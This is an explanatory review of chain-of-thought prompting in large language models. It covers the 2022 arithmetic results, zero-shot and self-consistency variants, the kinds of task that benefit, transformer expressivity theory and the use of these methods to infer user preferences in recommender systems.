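# Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models and Its Use in Inferring User Preferences

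## Basic ideas: language models, prompts and records of user behaviour

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives its answer. In 2022 the technique seemed to help only very large models, and it became a leading example in the argument that reasoning emerges as models grow. Researchers have since used it to infer what a person likes from clicks, purchases, reviews and conversations. It is harder to tell whether the written steps help with this task than with arithmetic, because a person's taste has no established correct answer to check against.

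### How language models work and learn

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word. The model writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation, so whatever it has already written becomes part of the input for the next token.

The network's output depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Large Language Models for User Interest Journeys* (Christakopoulou, Lalama and colleagues, 2023) reports that PaLM, a Google model from 2022, had 540 billion parameters and learned from 780 billion tokens of web pages, books, code and conversations. A model's scale is also commonly measured by its training compute, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines as the total number of operations used in training. The usual unit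 is the floating-point operation, or FLOP.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, training adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in its training text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers, a scoring rule or another model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Fine-tuning is a broader term for training a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job.

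In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, each an input with its output, followed by a new input for the model to complete. The model's parameters do not change. In one example from Christakopoulou and colleagues, the input is a list of titles that includes "Two-Angle Bisectors", "Cyclic Quad" and "Circumcircles", and the output is the interest behind them, "Olympiad Geometry". A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. Chain-of-thought prompting in its original form is few-shot prompting with the intermediate steps written into the examples.

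### Preference mining

Preference mining means inferring what a person likes or avoids from records of their behaviour or from what they write. The term comes from database and data-mining research of the early 2000s. *Preference Mining* (Holland, Ester and Kießling, 2003), published in the proceedings of the European data-mining conference PKDD, used it for a method of extracting preferences from the logs of online shops. That paper cites a 2002 paper by Ko and Lee with "User Preference Mining" in its title. *Preference Mining and Preference Repositories* (Holland, 2004) described preference mining as a technology for detecting preferences in a user's earlier shopping or browsing.

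In the 2003 method, a preference is an ordering, "A is better than B", over the values of an attribute such as a book's author or binding. A customer prefers y to x whenever freq(x) < freq(y), where freq(x) is the number of times the value x appears in the customer's log. Holland and colleagues give the example of a customer whose log contains Douglas Adams 50 times, Edgar Wallace 49 times, and three other authors two or three times each. The rule alone would rank Adams above Wallace because of a single entry. Their algorithm therefore groups similar counts first, and infers that this customer likes both Adams and Wallace.

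A count of zero is harder to interpret. A book buyer who has never chosen a paperback presumably knows that paperbacks exist, so the zero suggests dislike, but a buyer who has never chosen a particular author may not have heard of that author. Holland and colleagues let the algorithm infer a dislike only when the customer knows all the options.

To test the method, the researchers wrote 35 artificial customer profiles, each with two to six preferences, simulated 25 to 50 queries per customer and compared the mined preferences with the profiles. For preferences over categories, about 60% of those the method reported were correct, and it found 38% of the true ones. For combined preferences, such as author first and binding second, it found only 15%. These results are modest and come from simulated customers, but the profiles gave the researchers a list of true preferences to check against,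 which a log of real behaviour does not contain. When they ran the algorithms on the log of a real comparison shop with more than 500 users, they could describe the mined preferences but reported no accuracy for them.

This kind of counting works only on attributes already recorded in a database. Later recommender systems avoided that limit by encoding each user's history as a vector, a long list of numbers, but Christakopoulou and colleagues describe these vectors as hard to examine or interpret. A language model can instead take in titles, product descriptions and reviews as text and state a preference in words, at whatever level of detail the words allow. That detail matters to users. In interviews by the same Google team, one person who had filed an interest under "gardening" went on to describe it as "designing hydroponic systems for small spaces", which a shop's database is unlikely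 to have a column for.

Naming a user's interest is a different task from predicting what the user will choose. The Google system sorted a user's history into clusters and had a language model name each cluster, but the team left using those names to make recommendations for future work.

### The next-item test

Most research on recommendation measures how well a model predicts users' past interactions with items. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) defines an interaction as any recorded event that links a user to an item, such as a rating, click, purchase or review. A user's interactions in chronological order form an interaction history. In the usual test, researchers hide the last item in the history and the model predicts it from the earlier ones, either by ranking the items in a catalogue or by generating the item's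 name or code.

Kang and McAuley (2018), in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, used a test setup that many later researchers copied. Their model, SASRec, is a small network with the same general design as a language model, but it works on item numbers instead of words. For each user, they kept the most recent action for testing and the second most recent for tuning the model's settings, and trained on everything before. This setup is called leave-one-out. Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Split*, looked at 75 papers from three leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 and found some version of it in 77.3% of them. They also point out a flaw in it. Because users' last actions fall on different dates, a model that has to predict one person's choice from March may have trained on what other people did in June, which would not be available in real use.

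Two scores dominate. Suppose the model ranks the hidden item of user *u* at position *r_u*, and there are *N* users. Then

$$\text{Recall@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} \mathbf{1}[r_u \le k] \qquad\quad \text{NDCG@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} \frac{\mathbf{1}[r_u \le k]}{\log_2(1 + r_u)}$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the item is among the top *k* and as 0 otherwise. Recall@k is thus the share of users whose hidden item made the top *k*. Some researchers call it Hit@k or the hit ratio, and Kang and McAuley note that the two are the same when there is only one hidden item. NDCG@k, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, also gives credit for position. *A Survey on Sequential Recommendation* (2024) has the formula in this one-item form.

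With *k* = 10, a hidden item that the model ranks third counts as a full hit for Recall@10 and adds 1/log₂(1 + 3) = 1/log₂(4) = 0.5 to the sum for NDCG@10. It would have added 1 in first place, about 0.29 in tenth place and nothing in eleventh place. If a second user's hidden item ranked fortieth, the averages over the two users would be 0.5 for Recall@10 and 0.25 for NDCG@10.

Scores in published work are often far lower than that. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) reported a Recall@10 of 0.0648 on Amazon beauty products, the best of the methods compared. At that score, the right product reached the top ten for about one user in fifteen. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported an increase in Recall@5 on Amazon video games from 0.0710 to 0.0847. This is a relative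 gain of 19.3%, and it put the right product in the top five for between one and two more users in every hundred.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when they use the same metric. Kang and McAuley reported a Hit@10 of 0.4854 for SASRec on Amazon beauty products, while Rajput and colleagues reported a Recall@10 of 0.0605 for it on data from the same category. The two versions of the dataset differ, but the larger reason is probably the number of products each hidden item was ranked against. Kang and McAuley used 100 random products, so a random ranking would put the hidden item in the top ten about a tenth of the time, compared with less than once in a thousand tries for a catalogue of more than ten thousand products.

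In their results, a baseline that ranked items by overall popularity, without using any information about the individual user, scored 0.4003 on the beauty data, against SASRec's 0.4854. A model can therefore score fairly well on this test by favouring popular items, with little knowledge of the user.

### Semantic IDs

A model that generates its prediction needs a way to write down an item. Titles are long and sometimes ambiguous. Traditional systems use arbitrary numbers, such as "movie #4200", an example from *IDs That Mean Something* (Li, Salah and colleagues, 2026). These numbers carry no information about the item, so what a system learns about one film's number doesn't transfer to similar films. A semantic ID is a compromise between titles and numbers. It represents an item with a short sequence of special tokens, designed so that similar items share tokens. For example, an item with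 the ID (10, 21, 35) should resemble the item (10, 21, 40) more than the item (10, 23, 32).

Rajput and colleagues introduced generative recommendation with such IDs in a system called TIGER. A text encoder first turns an item's title, price, brand and category into a vector. The system then compresses the vector and compares it with a codebook, a learned list of 256 reference vectors. The position of the nearest reference vector becomes the first code. The system subtracts that reference vector, looks up the remainder in a second codebook, and repeats the step with a third, so each code describes a finer detail. A fourth code separates items that share the first three. When the team replaced these IDs with random codes of the same length, Recall@10 on the beauty data fell from 0.0648 to 0.0434, which suggests that the shared codes improve recommendations. Li and colleagues report that Google,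 Meta and the Chinese video platform Kuaishou have also deployed semantic IDs outside generative systems, in models that rank candidates.

TIGER was a small network of about 13 million parameters, trained from scratch on sequences of codes. A large language model has already learned a great deal about how people use a word like "shampoo" from its pretraining text, but it has learned nothing about the tokens of a semantic ID, because engineers add those to the vocabulary after pretraining. In an example from *Fine-grained Semantics Integration for Large Language Model-based Recommendation* (2026), three tokens with the codes 236, 231 and 226 stand for a "Relay/Capacitor Hard Start Kit". Zhu and colleagues write that such tokens have "no inherent meaning to a pretrained language model", and they give each one random initial values. Before their model does any reasoning, they fine-tune it to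 translate between IDs and titles in both directions, and to predict the next item from histories in either form. Without that training, a model might write a sensible paragraph about someone's taste in shampoo but be unable to produce the code for a matching product.

### Choices as evidence of preference

The next-item test measures how well a model predicts what someone did next. People who use it to study preferences must also assume that past interactions are a meaningful proxy for what users prefer, an assumption Mancino and colleagues state explicitly. It can fail when a person buys a gift, clicks on a headline out of irritation, or takes the cheapest charger in the shop. People also choose only from what a system has shown them, and they may never have seen an item they didn't touch, which is the same problem of zero counts from 2003. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel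 behavior* (2026) cites growing criticism that metrics such as NDCG treat behaviour as the truth about satisfaction.

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the interests that 698 news readers had stated in their profiles with the categories of news they clicked on. For 77% of readers, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, but randomly reshuffling the stated interests among readers still gave a match for about 62%. Of the categories that appeared in either a reader's stated interests or their clicks, on average only 23% appeared in both, compared with 16% after reshuffling. Neither record is simply the correct one, since people may leave interests out of a profile or list ones they would like to have. A model could predict these readers' clicks very well but describe their stated interests poorly, or the reverse.

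When a language model writes out someone's preferences and then predicts their next purchase, the description and the prediction need separate tests, and the standard scores measure only the prediction. Three questions follow. Does writing intermediate steps improve a model's answers, and on what kinds of problem? Did models begin to benefit from such steps only when they became large? Does the benefit extend from problems with checkable answers to inferring a particular person's preferences?

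## How chain-of-thought prompting works and where it helps

Much of the early evidence on having models write out their steps comes from school arithmetic, where answers are easy to check. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022 in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Earlier researchers had taught models to write out their working by training them on large sets of worked solutions, which are expensive to collect. Wei and colleagues instead put a few worked solutions into the prompt.

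### Examples with the working shown

Each example in the prompt has a question, a chain of thought and an answer. The team compared this with direct prompting, in which the examples have only a question and an answer.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" compares two prompts that start with the same example, about a man who has five tennis balls and buys two more cans of three. The direct prompt gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought prompt first shows that two cans of three make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts then ask how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. Given the direct prompt, the model incorrectly answered 27. Given the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

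The tennis-ball example shows the model what form an answer should take. It doesn't contain the solution to the apple problem, which needs a subtraction. When the model reaches the last sum, the 3 is already in the text, so the model only has to add 6.

The team wrote eight examples by hand, about things like trees, parked cars and lollipops, and used them for four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. The fifth, AQuA, is multiple choice, so they used four examples from its training set instead. They did not tune the wording of the eight handwritten examples to improve the scores. The models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so each question produced one chain and one answer.

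### The 2022 results

Wei and colleagues tested five families of models: GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI, and LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google. The tasks covered arithmetic, commonsense questions and symbolic puzzles, such as joining the last letters of several words. The hardest arithmetic benchmark for these models was GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school word problems. The table shows the percentage of its 1,319 test problems that the largest model in each family solved.

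| Model | Parameters | Direct prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 |

The best earlier result was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that researchers had fine-tuned on thousands of these problems and paired with a second model to check its solutions. PaLM and Codex beat it with eight examples in a prompt. Newer models passed all of these scores long ago, but the size of the gains explains why the technique spread so quickly. The smallest models gained nothing or got worse, which is the basis for the claim that reasoning emerges with scale.

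The gains depended on how many steps a problem needed. On problems with a single operation, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without chain-of-thought prompting, and GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8% when it wrote out steps. On a set of multi-step problems from the same collection, PaLM rose from 42.2% to 94.7% and GPT-3 from 33.8% to 91.7%. The gains differed partly because the models had little room to improve on the easy problems.

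Chain-of-thought prompting had mixed results on commonsense questions. PaLM improved from 80.5% to 95.4% at judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible, a task where it helps to first write down which sport the athlete plays. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, PaLM gained less than two points, and GPT-3 dropped from 79.5% to 73.5%.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's accuracy on the letter puzzle from 7.6% to about 99% for two-word names. With the same two-word examples in the prompt, the model also solved 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names, while direct prompting failed on both. The model could apply the procedure to names longer than those in the examples, but it became less reliable as the names got longer.

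### Which part of the chain matters

A prompt with written steps differs from a direct prompt in several ways. To find out which difference improved accuracy, Wei and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that keep one part of a method and remove the rest. Their most detailed ablations used LaMDA, which solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems with direct prompting and 14.3% with the full chain of thought.

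Chain-of-thought prompting seems to help on GSM8K because the hard part is turning the words of a problem into an equation. When the examples in the prompt contained only an equation before the answer, LaMDA solved 5.4% of the problems, no better than with direct prompting. On easier problems of one or two steps, the equation alone gave a good part of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. In one GSM8K problem, a table tennis player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. Prompted for the equation alone, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which uses minutes in place of points and gets the sum wrong. When it wrote out its reasoning in sentences first, it found that the second score was 4 × 1.25 = 5 and the total was 9.

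A longer answer also gives the model more computation before it answers. To test whether this helps by itself, the team had LaMDA write a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. It solved 6.4% of the problems, so the extra length alone did not help. However, LaMDA had not been trained to use such dots, so the result applies to prompting and doesn't show that wordless computation is useless in general.

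A third possibility is that the worked examples help the model draw on relevant knowledge from its training. If so, the reasoning should help about as much after the answer as before it. When the team moved the chain of thought to after the answer, LaMDA solved only 6.1% of the problems, and its accuracy on the letter puzzle fell from 77.5% to zero. The steps have to come first, which suggests that the model uses them to produce the answer.

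The exact wording of the examples mattered less for arithmetic than for other tasks. Two other members of the team wrote their own chains for the same eight questions, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% with them. Examples by crowd workers with no background in machine learning gave just under 13%, still about twice the score for direct prompting. But on a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who wrote the chains. In a preliminary trial on reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers failed to write a prompt that worked, and a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

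### Checking the chains by hand

A correct answer can follow from faulty steps, so the team read 50 of LaMDA's chains that had led to correct answers on GSM8K. Nearly all were sound, and only one or two had reached the right number by luck (two according to the paper's main text, one according to its appendix). In the case the appendix describes, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go to eat, and the question is how many remain. The model worked out that each group had 12 penguins and answered 12 without doing the subtraction.

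Of 50 chains examined that had led to wrong answers, 8% had only an arithmetic error, 16% had a wrong number in an otherwise correct argument, and 22% were missing one step. The other 54% would have needed substantial rewriting, almost always because the model had misunderstood the question.

The first of these checks is reassuring only for problems whose answers are hard to guess. Wei and colleagues point out that a model is unlikely to reach the correct number by accident when any number is possible, but their models reached right answers through wrong reasoning much more often on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Whether a user will like a film is a yes-or-no question, so a correct prediction is weak evidence that the explanation the model wrote beforehand is sound.

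### An instruction instead of examples

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that worked examples were not necessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model continue. This takes two calls to the model. The first produces the chain of thought. The second gives the model the question, the chain and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes.

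With a version of GPT-3, the instruction raised accuracy on MultiArith, the multi-step arithmetic set, from 17.7% to 78.7%, and on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight worked examples raised accuracy further, to 93.0% and 48.7%. Eight examples that gave only the answers reached 33.8% and 15.6%, far below the instruction alone. Most of the benefit therefore came from getting the model to write steps, and much less from showing it how to solve this type of problem.

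The researchers tried 16 different phrases on MultiArith. All the phrases that told the model to reason improved accuracy, but by very different amounts. "Let's think" gave 57.5%, about 21 points less than "Let's think step by step". "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, close to the 17.7% without any added phrase.

The instruction lowered accuracy on the commonsense questions in CommonsenseQA from 68.8% to 64.6%, partly because the model sometimes gave reasonable chains of thought without settling on one option. Asked what a person needs to get in shape, it wrote about exercise, diet and sleep, then picked three of the five options when the test allowed only one.

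Comparisons between direct and step-by-step prompting can mislead. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the step-by-step instruction raised measured accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. When the team changed the phrase that asks for the final answer, direct prompting scored 54.3% and step-by-step prompting scored 52.3%. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.7% probably reflects answers in an unusable format, and the large gain probably came from better formatting.

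### Voting over several chains

Greedy decoding produces a single chain, and one mistake in it can spoil the answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, instead had the model write many chains for the same question. At each step the model draws its next token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often, so the chains differ. The method, called self-consistency, ignores the chains themselves and counts their final answers. If the *m* chains end in answers *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, it returns

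$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

which is the answer with the most votes.

In one of their examples, a rider on a 60-mile bike trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. PaLM's greedy chain subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled chain calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and calculated 45 − 20 = 25. Suppose the model writes five chains and their answers are 25, 40, 25, 45 and 25. The method returns 25, the correct distance, because it has the most votes. Voting works because different correct chains reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. If the model makes the same mistake in most of its chains, the vote will return the wrong answer.

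Taking the most common answer from 40 chains per question raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. This requires much more computation because the model writes 40 solutions instead of one, though Wang and colleagues suggest that five or ten chains bring most of the gain. They also found that accuracy tended to be higher when more chains agreed on the winning answer, so a narrow vote is a useful warning that the model may be wrong.

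Voting even helped on some tasks where a single chain lowered accuracy. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% with direct prompting, 81.0% with one chain and 88.4% with the vote.

The method needs answers that can match exactly, such as a predicted star rating or a choice among ten products. Two paragraphs about someone's taste in films will almost never be identical, even if they agree in substance. Wang and colleagues note that open-ended text would first need some measure of whether two answers agree.

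### Which kinds of problem benefit

In published comparisons, chain-of-thought prompting has helped mainly with symbolic, mathematical and logical tasks. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 4,642 papers from three research conferences held that year and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct prompting, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks together, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought prompting and 56.1 without it.

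Their explanation depends on whether people agree on a formal system for solving the problem. There is one for multiplying 12 by 4, but not for a CommonsenseQA question about where on a river you could fill a cup while holding it upright, even though answering that question takes some thought.

The team then ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models and found the same split. Gains on GSM8K reached 66.9 points for one model, while scores on commonsense and reading-comprehension questions hardly moved. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. This is a rough way to sort questions, since it depends partly on the model's output, but it fits the other results. There were exceptions outside mathematics and logic. Ten of the 14 models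 improved on StrategyQA, and six improved on a set of puzzles that includes murder mysteries. Both datasets were designed to require several steps.

Sprague and colleagues tested what the written steps contribute by separating planning from execution. For arithmetic problems, the model first wrote a short Python program as its plan. Then the model either answered directly from the program or worked through it step by step, or a Python interpreter ran it. For many of the models and datasets, having a plan produced only a small part of the gain. Working through the plan in writing produced much more, and the interpreter did better than the model in most cases. Written steps seem to help mainly by letting a model keep track of a calculation, which conventional software does more reliably.

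The gains can also be limited to problems that closely resemble the worked examples. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) describes tests on a classical planning problem, in which the model has to find a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The examples helped with very similar problems, but the improvement quickly disappeared on larger or more general ones, even though the procedure they showed would have solved those too. PaLM's drop in accuracy on longer names was a milder case of the same weakness.

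Writing out steps makes models perform worse on some tasks. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* lists three: picking up statistical patterns from examples without being told a rule, recognising images, and sorting items by a pattern that has exceptions. People also do worse on these tasks when they think aloud.

Inferring a person's preferences seems more like the tasks where chain-of-thought prompting brings small gains than like arithmetic. There is no accepted formula for inferring someone's tastes from a list of purchases, and people's habits often follow loose patterns with exceptions. Writing out the steps could help with the parts that involve bookkeeping, such as counting how often an author appears in a log or checking which purchases came last. This is an argument from analogy, and only tests on preference data can settle it.

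### Models that write steps unprompted

The early experiments used models that usually gave only an answer unless the prompt led them to write out steps. Many newer models write out steps for reasoning problems on their own, because their developers trained them on text that includes such steps. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought unprompted. Asking for steps in the prompt therefore helps less with both kinds of model.

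In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured how much chain-of-thought prompting helps. They used 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each model every question 25 times with an instruction to think step by step and 25 times with one to answer directly.

The step-by-step instruction generally raised average scores among the five models without built-in reasoning. Scores rose by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the smallest gain, 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, could have been chance. But the instruction sometimes made answers less consistent. Gemini 1.5 Pro did 17.2% worse with it when a question counted as solved only if all 25 attempts were correct. The steps apparently helped with hard questions but introduced occasional errors on questions the model would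 otherwise have got right every time.

The three reasoning models benefited little or not at all. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%, and responses took 20% to 80% longer. Because these models use their built-in reasoning under either instruction, the comparison measures the effect of the extra sentence, not the value of the reasoning itself.

Worked examples, the original form of chain-of-thought prompting, can now lower scores. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K. Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for mathematics by its developer, solved 83.8% of the problems when given only the question. PaLM, with more than 70 times as many parameters, had scored 56.9% in 2022. Adding worked examples from the benchmark's training set reduced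 Mathstral's score to 74.2% at best, while adding "Let's think step by step" raised it to 86.1%. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model of similar size, gained more from the instruction, rising from 67.3% with the question alone to 81.4%.

Pushkin and colleagues suggest that human-written examples distract a model that already has its own way of laying out a solution, because it also has to imitate the examples' style and format. Another of their results supports this explanation, since Mathstral's score recovered to as much as 85.5% when they replaced the human-written examples with solutions it had written itself. They tested only three models on one benchmark, though, so the finding may not carry over to other subjects or to much larger models.

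Because models now reason unprompted, it has also become harder to define a direct answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent the model from writing out its reasoning in the direct condition. They then tested 29 downloadable models and several larger ones in two ways. In the first, they asked only for the final answer. In the second, they forced a direct answer by writing the start of the reply themselves and cutting the model off after 16 more tokens.

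The requests often failed. On GSM8K, the 29 models gave answers longer than 16 tokens in 43% of cases on average, and most of those longer answers contained real steps towards the solution. Even when the prompt forbade working under any circumstances, about a third of the answers were still that long.

The choice of baseline greatly changes the measured benefit. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that the team ran with its reasoning mode switched off, was the most accurate they tested on mathematics. On competition problems, it gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought prompting compared with requested answers and 16.0 points compared with forced ones. The smaller gain does not show that a strong model no longer needs written steps, because the model wrote them in both conditions. In about one in five pairs of models, the choice of baseline also reversed which model gained more.

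Which baseline is better depends on the purpose. A company that will ask its model for short answers should measure the gain against that request. Forcing the answer better shows what the written steps contribute, but starting the model's reply and cutting it short can disturb its answers in other ways.

This problem probably affects the 2022 results less, because Wei and colleagues' direct prompts included examples that gave only the answer. When Ariel and colleagues added five such examples to their own GSM8K prompts, the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The split between kinds of task also appears in the newer data. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, the typical model gained only 0.7 points from writing out its steps.

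It is difficult to compare answers with and without reasoning cleanly on the newest systems, because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. A tester who wants a direct answer has to either ask for one, which the model may not give, or write the start of the reply where the developer allows it.

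## Why written steps help a model and how models are trained to produce them

Written steps help most with problems that take many operations in a row, partly because of how language models are designed. Nearly all are transformers, networks that represent each token as a vector and update these vectors in a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, all the vectors update at the same time, each using information from the others. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces the next token.

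A longer prompt gives each layer more vectors to work on but doesn't add layers, so the number of operations the model can do in sequence in a single pass stays the same. Writing tokens lets the model do more operations in sequence, because each new token becomes part of the input and the next pass can start from a result that an earlier pass finished. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes *T* tokens as putting the information through *T* passes in sequence.

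### Problems that need steps and problems that do not

Suppose five books stand on a shelf in the order ABCDE, and each instruction in a list is either to swap the first two books or to move the last book to the front. The instructions "swap, move, swap" give BACDE, then EBACD, then BEACD. The same instructions in the order "swap, swap, move" end with EABCD. The final arrangement therefore depends on the order of the instructions, not just on how often each one appears.

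A model that writes down the arrangement after every instruction only has to apply one instruction at a time. A model that answers immediately has to combine the whole list within its fixed number of layers. It could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which would take three rounds for eight instructions and ten for about a thousand. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers does not.

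Some problems that people solve step by step do not, in principle, require a model to write out steps. One example is parity, the problem of deciding whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A person might go through the list switching between "odd" and "even", but the answer depends only on the number of ones, which a transformer can count in one pass if it stores its internal numbers precisely enough. The same applies to counting how often an author appears in a purchase log, though written steps may still make a model more reliable at it.

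### What the theorems prove

Researchers describe these limits by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. These circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The class NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough for the pairwise method on the bookshelf.

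*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that place a transformer's single pass inside TC⁰. These results assume logarithmic precision, meaning that the number of bits used to store each value is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. If they are, no single pass can solve the bookshelf problem for lists of every length. With a fixed number of bits, a single pass is weaker still and provably cannot compute parity on long inputs.

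Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied two kinds of school mathematics problems, arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, using whole numbers modulo a prime to avoid rounding. If the same conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers will fail to answer some of these problems directly once they are long enough, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial. With written steps, five layers and a fixed width are enough for arithmetic expressions of any length, and four layers are enough for the equations. For arithmetic, the model copies out the expression repeatedly, simplifying one operation each time.

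How much written steps help a model depends on how many there are. The table gives the main results of *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) for an input of length *n*.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Logarithmic precision |
| About log *n* | Little or nothing more | Logarithmic precision |
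| About *n* | Any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, such as the bookshelf | Idealised attention and a small change to the network's normalisation; a real gain only if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| A polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | The same idealisations |

These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with the right parameter values. They don't guarantee that training will produce those values or predict how long a problem must be before a particular model fails.

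In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models also failed when they were trained with the intermediate results as extra targets but couldn't write those results before answering, so the benefit of written steps did not come only from richer training data.

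He and colleagues measured how many rearrangements a model can follow in a single pass on a similar problem with 60 possible answers. Models with two, four and eight layers could follow about 8, 30 and 110, even on longer lists. Four-layer models that wrote the result after every rearrangement were always correct on lists of up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with meaningless text, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. Training also failed to find some solutions that exist in theory. Models without written steps reached only 25% accuracy on a related problem that a shallow circuit can solve.

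Large models rely on their chains too. When the team replaced the chains of four open reasoning models with filler, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The drop doesn't show that every possible model would need written steps, because nobody knows how many of these problems a single pass could solve in principle. Written steps also don't guarantee success. Even with its full chain, Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 62% of four-step rearrangement problems and 29% of eight-step ones.

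### Meaningless tokens can also help

A longer answer can help a model even when it contains no intermediate results to feed back into the input. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) found problems on which a row of dots helps, after special training. Dots did not help in the 2022 test, which Li and colleagues explain by the fact that dots carry no intermediate results.

In one of their problems, called 3SUM, the model receives a list of numbers and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring carries. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in zero. A small transformer with 34 million parameters reached 100% accuracy when it could produce dots before its answer. Without dots, it failed to solve the task, even with five times as many training steps.

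The dots help because they give the model extra positions to compute in. One position can add 05 and 75 while another adds 75 and 22, and the next layer can check all the sums for a matching third number at once. This allows more parallel computation but no more sequential steps, and a transformer with a polynomial number of dots still can't solve anything outside TC⁰. Dots could speed up the search for matching triples, but they would not solve the bookshelf problem for long lists.

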